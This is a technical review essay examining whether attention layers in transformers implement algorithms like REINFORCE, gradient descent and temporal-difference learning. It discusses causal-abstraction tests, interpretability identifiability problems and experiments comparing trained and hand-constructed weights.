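The comparison is harder when a model divides the mechanism among several heads. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so two linear heads that weight the examples by $3r_i$ and $-2r_i$, with the same value and output matrices, are together equivalent to one head that weights them by $r_i$. Someone who examined only the second head would conclude that it favours bad examples. The match is visible only in the sum over heads, and in a model with thousands of heads it isn't obvious which ones to add up.

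### Swapping internal values between prompts

Experimenters test whether a model and an algorithm have the same causal structure by changing something inside the model and comparing the result with that of the same change in the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this idea, known as causal abstraction, to define implementation. It represents the algorithm as a set of variables, each a fixed function of earlier ones. A network implements the algorithm if parts of the network can be paired with the variables so that intervening on a part always has the same effect as intervening on its variable.

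The most common such test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on a base prompt and on a source prompt, copies the value of one internal part from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model's output agrees with the algorithm's.

For reward-weighted aggregation, the obvious variables are the weights on the examples. The base prompt contains the three outputs from the previous section, with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The source prompt has the same texts, but the middle one scores 0.9. If we copy only the middle example's weight into the base run, the raw linear layer's update should change from (0.267, 0.167) to (0.267, 0.300), and the probability of the middle output should rise from 36.3% to 39.5%. A model that produces the right outputs with a different mechanism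 might not respond this way.

Swaps can also distinguish between variants. In the raw linear layer, copying the middle score has the same effect as copying the middle weight. In the centred layer, copying the score raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.633, which lowers the weights of the other two examples. Copying the weight does not change them.

The parts of a network that correspond to an algorithm's variables are rarely single neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both pairs match or both differ). The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two answers. Researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to these intermediate answers, but they did find the answers after rotating the space of a hidden layer. The definition therefore lets researchers translate the network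 into new variables before pairing them with the algorithm's. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction carries over to a reparameterised model, so under this definition equivalent weights guarantee the same causal structure.

It is difficult to decide how much translation to allow. Geiger and colleagues compare the natural algorithm with a circuit that makes the first comparison and then computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The circuit never compares the second pair separately, but one can work out the result of that comparison from the circuit's two variables, so a suitable translation turns one algorithm into the other. Whether the circuit implements the natural algorithm depends on which translations are allowed, and the definition does not specify this.

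### What "functionally similar" claims

Kaneko and Baldwin say that a computational structure "where attention weights track reward values" emerges in pretrained models. This claim concerns an internal variable and its role, so it belongs to the level of causal structure. They reject the idea that the pretrained and constructed weights are identical. They also don't claim that the weights are equivalent, and they compare no matrices that would support such a claim.

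Tracking the score is a weaker condition than the equality between weight and score in the theorem's construction. A weight tracks the score if it tends to be larger when the score is larger. One could treat this as a less detailed algorithm, in which each example's weight is some increasing function of its score. Geiger and colleagues accept such differences in detail. For example, stochastic gradient descent is a general algorithm, Adam is a more specific version of it, and Adam with a given learning rate is more specific still.

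On this reading, the claim could well be true of pretrained models without supporting the comparison with REINFORCE, which requires weights proportional to the centred scores. Softmax attention to high scores, copying the best example and a mild preference for good examples would all fit the less detailed algorithm. Showing that a model implements even that algorithm requires evidence from interchange interventions. Kaneko and Baldwin scale the whole output of certain heads up or down, which tests whether those heads matter but not whether a weight copied from another prompt has the calculated effect.

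### Implementing an update or coinciding with it

A related dispute concerns gradient descent. In the comments on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, davidad took the work as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process. nostalgebraist replied that calling such a layer an optimizer is vacuous unless it can adapt to a change of objective. Otherwise any program would count as an optimizer, since one can always pick a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does.

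According to nostalgebraist, the layer implements "gradient descent on squared error" as one fixed formula, not as a general gradient procedure applied to squared error. The difference would show if the loss were changed to absolute error, whose gradient depends only on whether each prediction is too high or too low, not on the size of the error. A general procedure would switch to the new gradient, whereas the constructed layer would keep taking squared-error steps.

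This seems right as an objection to the word "optimizer", but it doesn't undermine the narrower claim that the layer computes the same update as gradient descent for that loss. The test also has no sharp boundary. A layer that switched among three losses depending on the prompt would be more adaptable than one with a single loss, but it's unclear how many losses a layer would need to count as an optimizer.

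The REINFORCE construction does better on this test in one way, because REINFORCE maximises expected reward for any reward function and the prompt supplies the rewards. If someone rescored the same texts for brevity instead of accuracy, the layer would move towards the short ones without any change to its weights.

The layer is just as rigid in another way. It only adds up output vectors, with any output map fixed in its weights, and never computes the gradient that REINFORCE uses. The difference is visible with raw scores. Suppose the middle output in the example starts with a probability of 60% and the other two with 20% each. REINFORCE without a baseline would push the hidden state away from the middle output by 0.133, because its formula uses the current probabilities. The constructed layer would still push towards it by 0.167, as it did when all three were equally likely.

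With centred scores, the two updates match for any starting probabilities, so the update alone cannot show whether a layer computes a policy gradient or only adds up vectors. "Reward-weighted aggregation" describes what the layer does, while "implements REINFORCE" also wrongly implies that the layer would adjust if the output map changed.

### Whether the tests can single out one mechanism

Even if parts of a model pass every interchange test for reward-weighted aggregation, a different algorithm might pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network without attention, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, then counted the explanations that met the field's standards.

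They first looked for circuits, which are subnetworks that reproduce the full network's outputs on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, and the neurons in each could be consistently labelled as logic gates in more than 500 ways on average. They then took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched them under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so passing every intervention did not determine which algorithm the network used, or where.

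When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of matches in the algorithm-first search rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of all the networks they trained had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so language models may still have many explanations even though they learn a huge number of tasks.

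These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not arise in large language models, but they think anyone who believes it doesn't should show why. They also ask whether the problem matters, since several working explanations may be as good as one if the aim is to predict and control a model. That doesn't help much here, because asking whether pretrained models use reward-weighted aggregation or something else means asking which explanation is true.

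Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the translation from network to algorithm can be any invertible function, then any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for it. The proof mainly assumes that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. A sufficiently flexible translation can then extract the whole input from the hidden state, run the algorithm itself, and pick a hidden state that leads to the required answer.

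Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible translation, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. With a rotation, they got a near-perfect match only in the fully trained model.

The proof has the same gap as the transformer constructions, since it shows that a translation exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned translation on names absent from its training data, it failed. They conclude that generalisation to new cases should be a crucial part of such analyses. Geiger and colleagues likewise recommend judging claims of implementation by how well they generalise and predict. They also give some reason to allow only linear translations,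 as they knew of no causal variable that is represented non-linearly in a pretrained language model.

Restricting the translation to linear functions does not entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear translation can combine two unrelated directions in a model's hidden states so that they look like a single variable the model uses. One direction distinguishes between inputs, and the other changes the output when the hidden state is shifted along it. In one experiment, they trained such a translation to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. The translation passed the intervention tests, even though no competent English model would use gender this way.

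A second case was more plausible because Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, so it might have an internal variable for carrying the one. A linear translation slightly more flexible than a rotation found a variable that behaved correctly under swaps. But when the team deleted that variable's directions from the hidden state, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seemed to need them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the team notes that models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

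Researchers disagree about when such a result counts as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues earlier described a narrower case, in which one of the two directions normally has no effect on the output. They argued that explanations relying on that direction misrepresent the model. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction is not necessarily unfaithful. According to Méloux and colleagues, they also pointed out that the explanation was still useful for predicting and manipulating the model.

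This kind of error could easily occur with scored prompts. If one direction in the hidden state separates high scores from low ones, and another steers the model towards better text, a learned translation could link them even if the model never uses the scores. The construction specifies its variable in advance as the attention weights, which an experimenter can read and overwrite without learning a translation. But the experimenter must still choose the heads, and trying many combinations could turn up one that passes by accident. Choosing the heads on one set of texts and testing them on another would guard against this.

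### Predictions that separate the variants

We can also compare mechanisms by changing the prompt in ways that affect them differently. For the raw linear layer, adding a constant $c$ to every score changes the update to

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (r_i + c)\, y_i = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i\, y_i + \eta c\, \bar y$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the output vectors. Centring removes the constant before the layer uses the scores, and softmax weights do not depend on it either. Multiplying every score by $c$ makes both linear updates $c$ times as long, but in a softmax layer it has the same effect as dividing the temperature by $c$.

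If we swap the scores of examples $i$ and $j$ but leave their texts in place, both linear updates change by $\frac{\eta}{N}(r_j - r_i)(y_i - y_j)$, because the mean score stays the same. The softmax update changes by $(a_j - a_i)(y_i - y_j)$, where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the weights before the swap. The table gives the update for the usual three examples with $\eta = 1$, except in the row for the worst example, which gives that example's weight.

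| Change to the prompt | Linear, raw scores | Linear, centred scores | Softmax, one head, $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.267, 0.167) | (0.267, 0) | (0.260, 0.316) |
| Reorder the examples, each with its score | No change | No change | No change |
| Add 1 to every score | (0.267, 0.500) | No change | No change |
| Multiply every score by 10 | (2.667, 1.667), ten times longer | (2.667, 0), ten times longer | (0.981, 0.018), almost a copy of the best example |
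| None: weight on the worst example | 0.033, attracts | −0.133, repels | 0.212, attracts |
| Swap the best and worst scores, texts fixed | (−0.267, 0.167) | (−0.267, 0) | (−0.260, 0.316) |

Swapping scores is the best test of what the three variants have in common. It would not affect a model that identified good texts without using the scores. But it affects all three variants in much the same way, so a successful swap test is not evidence for REINFORCE over the other two.

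None of the three contains a term for position, so if reordering the examples changes a trained model's output, some other process is at work. The order matters particularly in Kaneko and Baldwin's prompts, where the scores ascend and the best example is also the most recent.

Adding a constant to every score distinguishes the raw linear layer from the other two. The effect can be large. When the constant is 1, the raw layer makes the middle output the most probable, at 44.3%, even though the differences between the scores haven't changed.

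This prediction assumes that the head reads scores on a linear scale. If it reads their logarithms, as some of the evidence on number representations suggests, then multiplying the scores adds a constant to what the head reads, so it should have the effect that the table gives for addition. A softmax head that reads natural logarithms at $\tau = 1$ would weight the examples in exact proportion to their scores, at 0.600, 0.333 and 0.067. A linear head that divides the raw scores by their total would produce the same weights. These two different mechanisms agree for every set of positive scores, which is a very simple case of the identifiability problem again.

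The centred layer differs from the others in how it treats below-average examples, but this difference is hard to detect from a model's outputs. In the earlier example, the worst output became less probable under every variant, whether its weight was positive or negative, because the other examples pulled the hidden state elsewhere. Models also tend to repeat text from their prompts, while the request for a new output discourages repetition. Comparing the prompt with a version without scores would control for both influences. But a softmax head would weight all the examples equally without scores, so adding the scores back would reduce the weight of a below-average example there too. It would be better to measure what the head adds to the hidden state, including the effect of its value and output matrices, since a head can also push the hidden state away from an example that it attends to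 strongly.

### Why rank correlations miss the scale

Kaneko and Baldwin rely mainly on Spearman correlation, which replaces each number with its rank before measuring how closely two lists agree. For the three examples, the weights in all three variants have a Spearman correlation of 1 with the scores. The weights 0.334, 0.333 and 0.332 also have a correlation of 1 with the scores, though they barely distinguish the examples.

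A rank correlation can show that higher scores go with larger weights, which supports the less detailed algorithm. It cannot test whether the weights are proportional to the scores, or whether doubling the scores doubles the update, because it would be the same for all three variants and for any other increasing function of the score. For example, multiplying all the scores by ten or subtracting their mean leaves their ranks unchanged.

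Testing the scale requires measuring the sizes of the weights. The scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 are evenly spaced, so a linear head should produce evenly spaced weights. In a softmax head, the gap between the top two weights should be $\exp(0.4/\tau)$ times the gap between the bottom two. This factor is 1.49 at $\tau = 1$ but only 1.04 at $\tau = \sqrt{128}$, where measurement noise could easily hide the difference between the gaps. Multiplying the scores by ten would raise the factor at $\tau = \sqrt{128}$ to 1.42, while a linear head's weights would stay evenly spaced.

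## Training on the task itself: when optimisation finds the constructed weights

Training can find hand-written weights, or weights equivalent to them, when the problem is simple and the training data contain only that problem. The clearest case is linear regression, where researchers trained a single attention layer on random problems and compared its matrices directly with hand-written ones. For algorithms that learn from rewards, the evidence is newer and depends more on what the experimenters fixed in advance.

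### One step of gradient descent as an attention layer

The regression construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Their prompt contains $N$ examples, each an input vector $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$ whose answer the model has to predict. Each token joins an input to its answer, and the query token has a zero in place of the answer. The matrices are

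$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

$W_0$ is the starting weight matrix of the linear model $y = Wx$ that the layer fits to the examples. The dot product of query and key is $x_i \cdot x$, which measures how closely the example's input resembles the new one. The value is $W_0 x_i - y_i$, the starting model's error on that example. If $W_0$ is zero, the layer adds $-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (x_i \cdot x)\, y_i$ to the answer slot, and flipping the sign at the end gives the prediction.

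One step of gradient descent on the mean squared error gives the same number. If $W$ starts at zero, the step changes it to $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, and multiplying this by $x$ gives $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x)$.

Suppose the hidden rule is $y = 2x$ and the prompt contains the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(-0.5, -1)$. With $\eta = 1$, one gradient step gives a slope of $\frac{1}{2}(2 + 0.5) = 1.25$, so the prediction for a new input of 0.5 is 0.625. The layer reaches the same prediction without computing a slope. It weights the answers 2 and −1 by 0.5 and −0.25, adds them and halves the total. The correct answer is 1, so one step is not enough to reach it.

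The regression layer computes attention weights from the similarity between two inputs, while the REINFORCE layer computes them from the score. With ten-dimensional inputs, the combined query-key matrix has rank ten in the regression layer and rank one in the REINFORCE layer. Evidence that training finds the regression layer is therefore only indirect evidence about the REINFORCE layer.

Akyürek and colleagues studied the same hypothesis in parallel in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2023). According to von Oswald and colleagues, the construction in that paper needs several successive layers, including feed-forward ones, to perform one gradient step with weight decay. Akyürek and colleagues showed that trained transformers perform as well as models fitted by gradient descent, but von Oswald and colleagues point out that training may not find the constructed weights. Their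 own construction uses a simpler layer, which allowed them to check whether training finds its weights.

### Comparing the trained layer with the constructed one

For the main experiment, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples. Each prompt used a new random linear rule and ten-dimensional inputs with entries between −1 and 1. The training loss was the squared error on the new input. The constructed layer had one free parameter, its learning rate, which they chose by searching over 10,000 problems.

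They measured the difference between the two layers' predictions on another 10,000 problems. Each layer's prediction is a linear function of the new input, so the derivative of the prediction with respect to that input (its sensitivity) is the linear model that the layer has built from the examples. They also compared these models in direction and size, and found almost perfect alignment over five training runs.

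They also compared the weights, using the products $W_O W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$. Multiplying one product by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the layer's output unchanged. After they corrected for this constant, the trained products looked the same as the constructed ones. They then averaged the trained and constructed products entry by entry, and the averaged layer had the same loss as both originals.

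Averaging is a demanding test because two networks can compute the same function, yet averaging their weights can still give a useless network. For example, if a network multiplies its input first by $a$ and then by $b$, the settings $(2, 3)$ and $(-2, -3)$ both multiply the input by six, but their average, $(0, 0)$, multiplies it by zero.

The learned weights are therefore equivalent to the constructed ones, which is a much stronger match than similar behaviour. This was easier to establish than it would be in a language model, because the inputs and answers had fixed slots in every token and no learned embedding could rotate them.

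The two layers also failed in the same way. When the team made the inputs larger than in training, both layers' error rose quickly and by the same amount. When they applied either layer repeatedly at full strength, the predictions soon diverged, but at 0.75 of the original strength, both layers reduced the loss steadily over 50 repetitions.

### Deeper models and softmax attention

The match with plain gradient descent ended when the models had more than one layer. A model that applied the same layer twice did better than two steps of gradient descent, so it must have been doing something else. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ described it well. In GD++, each layer changes the inputs as well as the predictions:

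$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The change shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most. Without it, a single step size is too large for some directions and too small for others. With 25 examples per prompt, the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, which measure this variation, ranged from 0.097 to 7.7 over 10,000 problems, a ratio of about 80. The trained model's $\gamma$ was 0.099, which by the formula reduces the ratio to at most 16.

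The original prediction was plain gradient descent, and GD++ was fitted after the fact. Fitting a five-layer model required a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The outputs then matched almost perfectly, but averaging the weights no longer worked except for some random seeds. The evidence for deeper models is therefore mainly behavioural, although the weights could still be matched in models that repeated one layer.

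Softmax attention made the match worse. A single softmax head could not perform as well as one gradient step with any of the learning rates and initial weights the team tried. Adding a second head improved both the performance and the match considerably. In the trained weights, the unwanted parts of the two heads' query-key matrices had opposite signs and almost cancelled out. This is the subtraction that could centre the scores in the REINFORCE construction. Here training produced it without its being built in, but it served a different purpose and helped on every training example.

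Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer model, with softmax attention in the first layer, on prompts in which the inputs and answers were separate tokens, as they would be in text. It needed about ten times as much training and matched only one gradient step, because the first layer had to copy each input and its answer into one token. Just before performance jumped, the first layer's output at an input token became very sensitive to the neighbouring answer token. With linear attention in both layers, they could not train the model successfully, although they had proved that weights exist that let a linear layer do this copying.

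### The lowest point of the loss and the path to it

A construction can have the lowest possible loss even if training never reaches it. For example, the loss $(ab - 1)^2$ is zero whenever $ab = 1$, but gradient descent that starts at $a = b = 0$ never moves, because both derivatives are zero there. If it starts nearby, it moves very slowly at first. Linear attention has a similar product structure, since its output depends on $W_O W_V$ multiplied by $W_K^\top W_Q$. Von Oswald and colleagues started from very small random weights and saw the loss drop abruptly at times that depended on the random seed. Using two heads instead of one made training more stable.

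Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out where the lowest point is. They considered a single linear attention layer trained on random regression problems with $n$ examples, in which the inputs come from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ and the hidden rule from a standard normal distribution. They proved that one global minimiser of the loss, up to rescaling, carries out a single step of preconditioned gradient descent. This means that the step has a different length in each direction. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs in direction $i$, the step length there is

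$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The one-dimensional case shows where this comes from. Let the inputs have variance 1 and let $S$ be the mean of their squares in the prompt. A step of length $a$ gives a slope $aS$ times the true one, so the expected loss is proportional to the average of $(aS - 1)^2$. This is smallest when $a$ is the average of $S$ divided by the average of $S^2$. For normal inputs these averages are 1 and $1 + 2/n$, so the best step is $n/(n+2)$, which matches the general formula. With few examples, $S$ varies a lot from prompt to prompt, so a shorter step avoids large errors.

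The table gives the step lengths for two-dimensional inputs with variances of 1 and 0.25.

| Examples in the prompt | Step where variance is 1 | Step where variance is 0.25 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.82 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 3.08 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 3.77 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Plain gradient descent would have a ratio of 1, so it is optimal only when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The best weights also depend on the number of examples and on the variances in the training problems. A trained layer therefore encodes properties of its training data along with the general procedure, and these properties may not hold for a new kind of prompt.

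The theorem describes the best weights but does not show whether gradient descent reaches them. The loss is non-convex even for one layer, so training may get stuck somewhere other than the lowest point. Ahn and colleagues report that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved shortly afterwards, in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), that gradient descent does converge to the same optimum for one linear layer on this task.

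For deeper models, Ahn and colleagues proved less. They fixed many entries of the matrices at zero and showed that a family of weights corresponding to preconditioned gradient descent contains points where the gradient of the loss is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a point could be a minimum or a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions. They also proved that the loss can have several critical points, but do not claim that all of them correspond to similar algorithms.

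Their experiments support a stronger conclusion than the proof does. They trained a three-layer linear model on five-dimensional problems with 20 examples, five times with different input distributions. The loss fell almost to zero, and the free part of each layer's query-key matrix converged to the inverse of the input covariance, up to scale. It did not move closer to a multiple of the identity, which plain gradient descent would require. When they freed more entries so that layers could also change the inputs, the weights converged to a generalised version of GD++. But they kept the remaining entries at zero throughout, so these runs do not show what a fully free model would learn.

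### Classification, softmax and two solutions

Language models choose among discrete tokens and use softmax attention, so a classification task is a closer test. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained a single attention layer on prompts with 100 labelled points on a sphere. In each prompt, five random directions defined the classes, and every point had the label of the nearest direction.

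They constructed softmax weights that perform one step of kernel gradient descent. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the step is an ordinary gradient step on a model built from these similarities. For inputs of length 1, the new point's score for each class comes from

$$c_\eta \sum_i y_i\, \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot x / \sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j \cdot x / \sigma^2)}$$

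where $y_i$ has a 1 for the example's class and zeros elsewhere. The constant $\sigma$ sets how close an example must be to count, and $c_\eta$ sets how confident the prediction is. The derivation starts from a model that considers all classes equally likely. The gradient's term for the current probabilities then raises or lowers all class scores equally, and the final softmax ignores it. Centred scores remove the corresponding term in the REINFORCE construction.

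After Dragutinović and colleagues chose $\sigma$ and $c_\eta$ by a search, the formula's predictions and sensitivities were very close to the trained layer's. The learned matrix products also resembled the constructed ones closely enough that both constants could be read off them. Training adapted $\sigma$ to the task, and a layer with $\sigma$ fixed at 1 gained little from the rest of the softmax mechanism. The constant $\sigma^2$ has the same function as the temperature in the softmax version of the REINFORCE layer. The theorem about that layer does not specify the temperature, but here the training problems determined it.

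Not every training run gave this solution. In the more common solution, called selection, the layer attends to the examples closest to the new point and copies their labels. In the other, called elimination, it attends to the most distant examples and counts their labels against the new point. Both came from the same architecture and task. Elimination shows that the warning about heads that attend to bad examples applies in practice, since a search for heads that attend to similar points would miss this solution.

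Whether to call selection "gradient descent" is partly a matter of description. The formula is a weighted vote among the examples, with more weight for closer ones, so it could also be described as a nearest-neighbour method. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly note that, in their own layer, a single gradient step from zero is equivalent to kernel smoothing. They argue that the gradient description is more useful for deeper models, in which successive layers reduce the same loss. But a match with a single layer is not evidence for one description over the other, and the REINFORCE theorem also concerns a single layer.

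### Failure outside the training distribution

A transformer that had learned a general method for regression should also work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Hill, Eyre and Creager tested this in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, using transformers trained on synthetic linear regression. The models failed when the distribution of the prompts shifted. The researchers consider this inconsistent with the models implementing ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting linear model directly.

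Their result is stronger evidence against least squares than against gradient descent. Suppose a layer takes one gradient step, with a length that recovers the true slope of 2 on the training inputs. If the inputs become three times as large, the same step gives a slope of 18, because the sum of squares is nine times as large. Least squares divides by that sum and still gives 2. A layer that fails in this way is still running the gradient step correctly, as von Oswald and colleagues found for their one-layer model. To rule out gradient descent, the trained model would have to be compared with a gradient step of the same fixed length.

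The match also gets worse with depth. Von Oswald and colleagues report that models with several different layers matched GD++ less well far from the training distribution. A formula that describes a model on familiar prompts may therefore be a local approximation to what the model does in general.

Hill and colleagues also found that prompts from the training distribution produced hidden states with nearly the same two dominant directions (the top two singular vectors), whereas other prompts did not. The strength of this pattern correlated highly with low error. This suggests that the learned procedure depends on the prompt resembling the training data, though the correlation doesn't show that the pattern causes good predictions. For scored examples, the corresponding test would use unusual score ranges, such as scores around 7,000 or below zero. A model that had learned a general way to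 weight examples should handle these, but one that had learned from common rating scales might not.

### Temporal-difference learning with softmax attention

Regression and classification prompts contain correct answers. Researchers have also trained transformers on prompts that contain rewards, but much of this work concerns policy evaluation, which is a different problem from the one REINFORCE solves. Policy evaluation keeps the policy fixed and estimates the value of each state, which is the expected total reward after it, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

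The standard method is temporal-difference (TD) learning. It compares the current estimate $v(s)$ with what happens one step later, when the agent has received a reward $R$ and reached a state $s'$. The temporal-difference error is

$$\delta = R + \gamma\, v(s') - v(s)$$

If the estimate for a state is 5, the reward is 1, the next state's estimate is 6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is $1 + 5.4 - 5 = 1.4$. The state has turned out better than expected, so the method raises its estimate by some fraction of 1.4.

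*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) gives softmax weights that run such an update in every layer. Each token contains a description of a state, the reward that followed, and two slots for value estimates. The attention weights come from the similarity between states, and the value matrix computes the TD error. Each layer then adds a weighted average of the errors to the estimate for the state in question:

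$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \sum_k K(s_k, s)\, \delta_k$$

where $K$ is the softmax weight. In one of the paper's experiments, a 15-layer model with these weights made smaller errors as the prompt grew longer, but its weights were written by hand, so this confirms the construction and not that training finds it.

The researchers trained a three-layer model on a family of small random problems called Boyan's chain. Each problem had its own transitions, state descriptions and rewards, and the prompt contained ten transitions. The rule for updating the model's weights was itself TD learning, so the model had no intermediate steps to copy. The learned value matrix had positive weights on the reward and the next state's value, and a negative weight on the current value, as the formula requires. The learned query-key matrix was nearly diagonal, as in the construction.

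The learned weights do match the construction, but the model had little freedom to learn anything else. When each state is described by four numbers, the value and query-key matrices have 49 entries each, and the researchers fixed all but 30 of the 98 at zero. They also built in the step that multiplies each estimate by $\gamma$ and moves it to the preceding transition. Training had to find which parts of the state descriptions to compare and what to write into two slots. The matrices shown come from the training step with the best match, and the curves tracking the match also stop there, so the result doesn't show that training settles on the construction.

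The fixed zeros matter even more for the comparison with reward-weighted aggregation, in which scores set the attention weights, because they prevented the query-key matrix from using the rewards in the main experiment. A second experiment allowed the matrix to compare rewards with state descriptions, and the match with the construction remained, although this run also had an artificial push towards attending to the same state. But the measure of the match covers only how state descriptions are compared, so it would not detect any influence of the rewards on attention. The rewards enter this algorithm through the content that the heads move.

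The paper also proves that the constructed weights are a global minimiser of a training loss, defined as the size of the average TD update to the model's parameters. This loss is zero whenever the updates cancel out on average, so "global minimiser" means only that TD training would not, on average, move the model away from these weights. Training might still never reach them, or might settle at other weights where the loss is also zero. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* had already proved a similar result for linear attention.

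The softmax proof holds only in the limit where the prompt becomes infinitely long and then the model becomes infinitely deep. For $L$ layers and $n$ transitions, its bound on the loss includes a constant times $L(2+\gamma)^{2L}/n$. Ignoring the constant, this term is about 178 for the experiment's values of $L = 3$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, and reducing it to 0.01 would take roughly 180,000 transitions. The proof also assumes that, for long prompts and $\gamma = 0.9$, each state gives more than 95% of its attention to earlier visits to the same state. The proof therefore describes an ideal case, and the explanation for the small trained model's behaviour has to come from the experiment.

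### Imitating an algorithm that improves a policy

The experiment closest to the REINFORCE construction is the one by Yu and colleagues, whose linear layer reads tokens made of an action and its reward. The task is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions with unknown average rewards. Their algorithm keeps two running totals for the actions tried so far, $g_t = \sum_s r_s x_s$ and $n_t = \sum_s x_s$, where $x_s$ has a 1 for the chosen action and zeros elsewhere. It computes the next policy's logits (the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities) as

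$$s_{t+1} = \frac{c}{t}\,(U g_t + V n_t)$$

The first total is a reward-weighted sum, and the second applies the constant penalty for repeated actions.

Yu and colleagues ran this algorithm on many random bandit problems, recorded its logits after each round, and trained the attention layer to reproduce those logits. They proved that, if the data cover the actions well enough, the layer with the lowest expected loss gives the same policy as the algorithm for every possible history. With enough recorded runs, the layer that best fits the data also gives this policy with high probability.

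The fit can be exact because the algorithm's logits are linear in two sums over the prompt, and a linear attention layer can compute those sums. The layer therefore has to learn essentially just the matrices $U$ and $V$. The theorems assume that the optimiser finds the best fit and don't cover the gradient steps that would lead there.

The experiment filled part of this gap. Yu and colleagues trained a layer on 100 runs of 30 rounds with ten actions and tested it on 64 new problems. The difference between its policy and the algorithm's quickly fell to rounding error. They did not compare the weights, but a layer this simple has few ways to give the right policy for many different histories without computing the same sums. In another test, they changed a single reward by 1. The effect rose briefly and then declined, as expected from a rule that averages over an ever longer history.

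Of the trained models considered here, this one comes nearest to reward-weighted aggregation. It shows that gradient training can teach a linear attention layer to weight earlier actions by their rewards, but the layer learned this rule because the rule generated every training target. The regression models were trained only on correct answers, so training had to find a method that produced them. In that respect, the regression evidence is stronger, even though the algorithm those models learned is further from REINFORCE.

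The bandit task also avoids most of the difficulties of a real prompt, because each of the ten actions has its own slot, with its reward in the same token. The baseline is a constant, so the experiment doesn't show that training would discover centring.

### From these tasks to ordinary text

These results make the pretraining claim more plausible in one respect, because they show that gradient training can find precise algorithms in attention layers, including some of the components a reward-weighting mechanism would need in a language model. In the regression experiments, one layer learned to join tokens that belong together, and pairs of softmax heads learned to cancel an unwanted average. There is also some evidence that small models are informative about training in general. Ahn and colleagues cite a later study in which common optimisers behaved much the same on linear transformers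 trained on regression as on practical transformers trained on language. However, that similarity concerns how the loss falls, not which algorithm the weights implement.

Even for regression, it is uncertain whether findings from small models hold for large ones. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that one gradient step is the best a single linear layer can do, which would explain why models learn it in training. A model with a second layer learned a better method instead. A pretrained model with dozens of layers could implement many more methods. If weighting examples by their scores helps it predict text, a REINFORCE step is only one way to weight them, and probably not the best. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process, though they suggest that language models use similar mechanisms.

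The training data are a bigger obstacle. Every experiment above used prompts from a single family of problems, on which the algorithm directly reduced the loss. Ordinary text gives a weaker incentive to favour highly rated examples. On a web page of product reviews, for example, a model predicts a new one-star review better by drawing on the earlier one-star reviews than by moving towards the five-star ones. Over many such pages, a model would benefit from learning which text goes with which score. It could then respond to a request for a higher score by producing text typical of that score, without computing a reward-weighted sum of the examples. Post-training on rewards might create a different incentive, but none of these experiments includes it.

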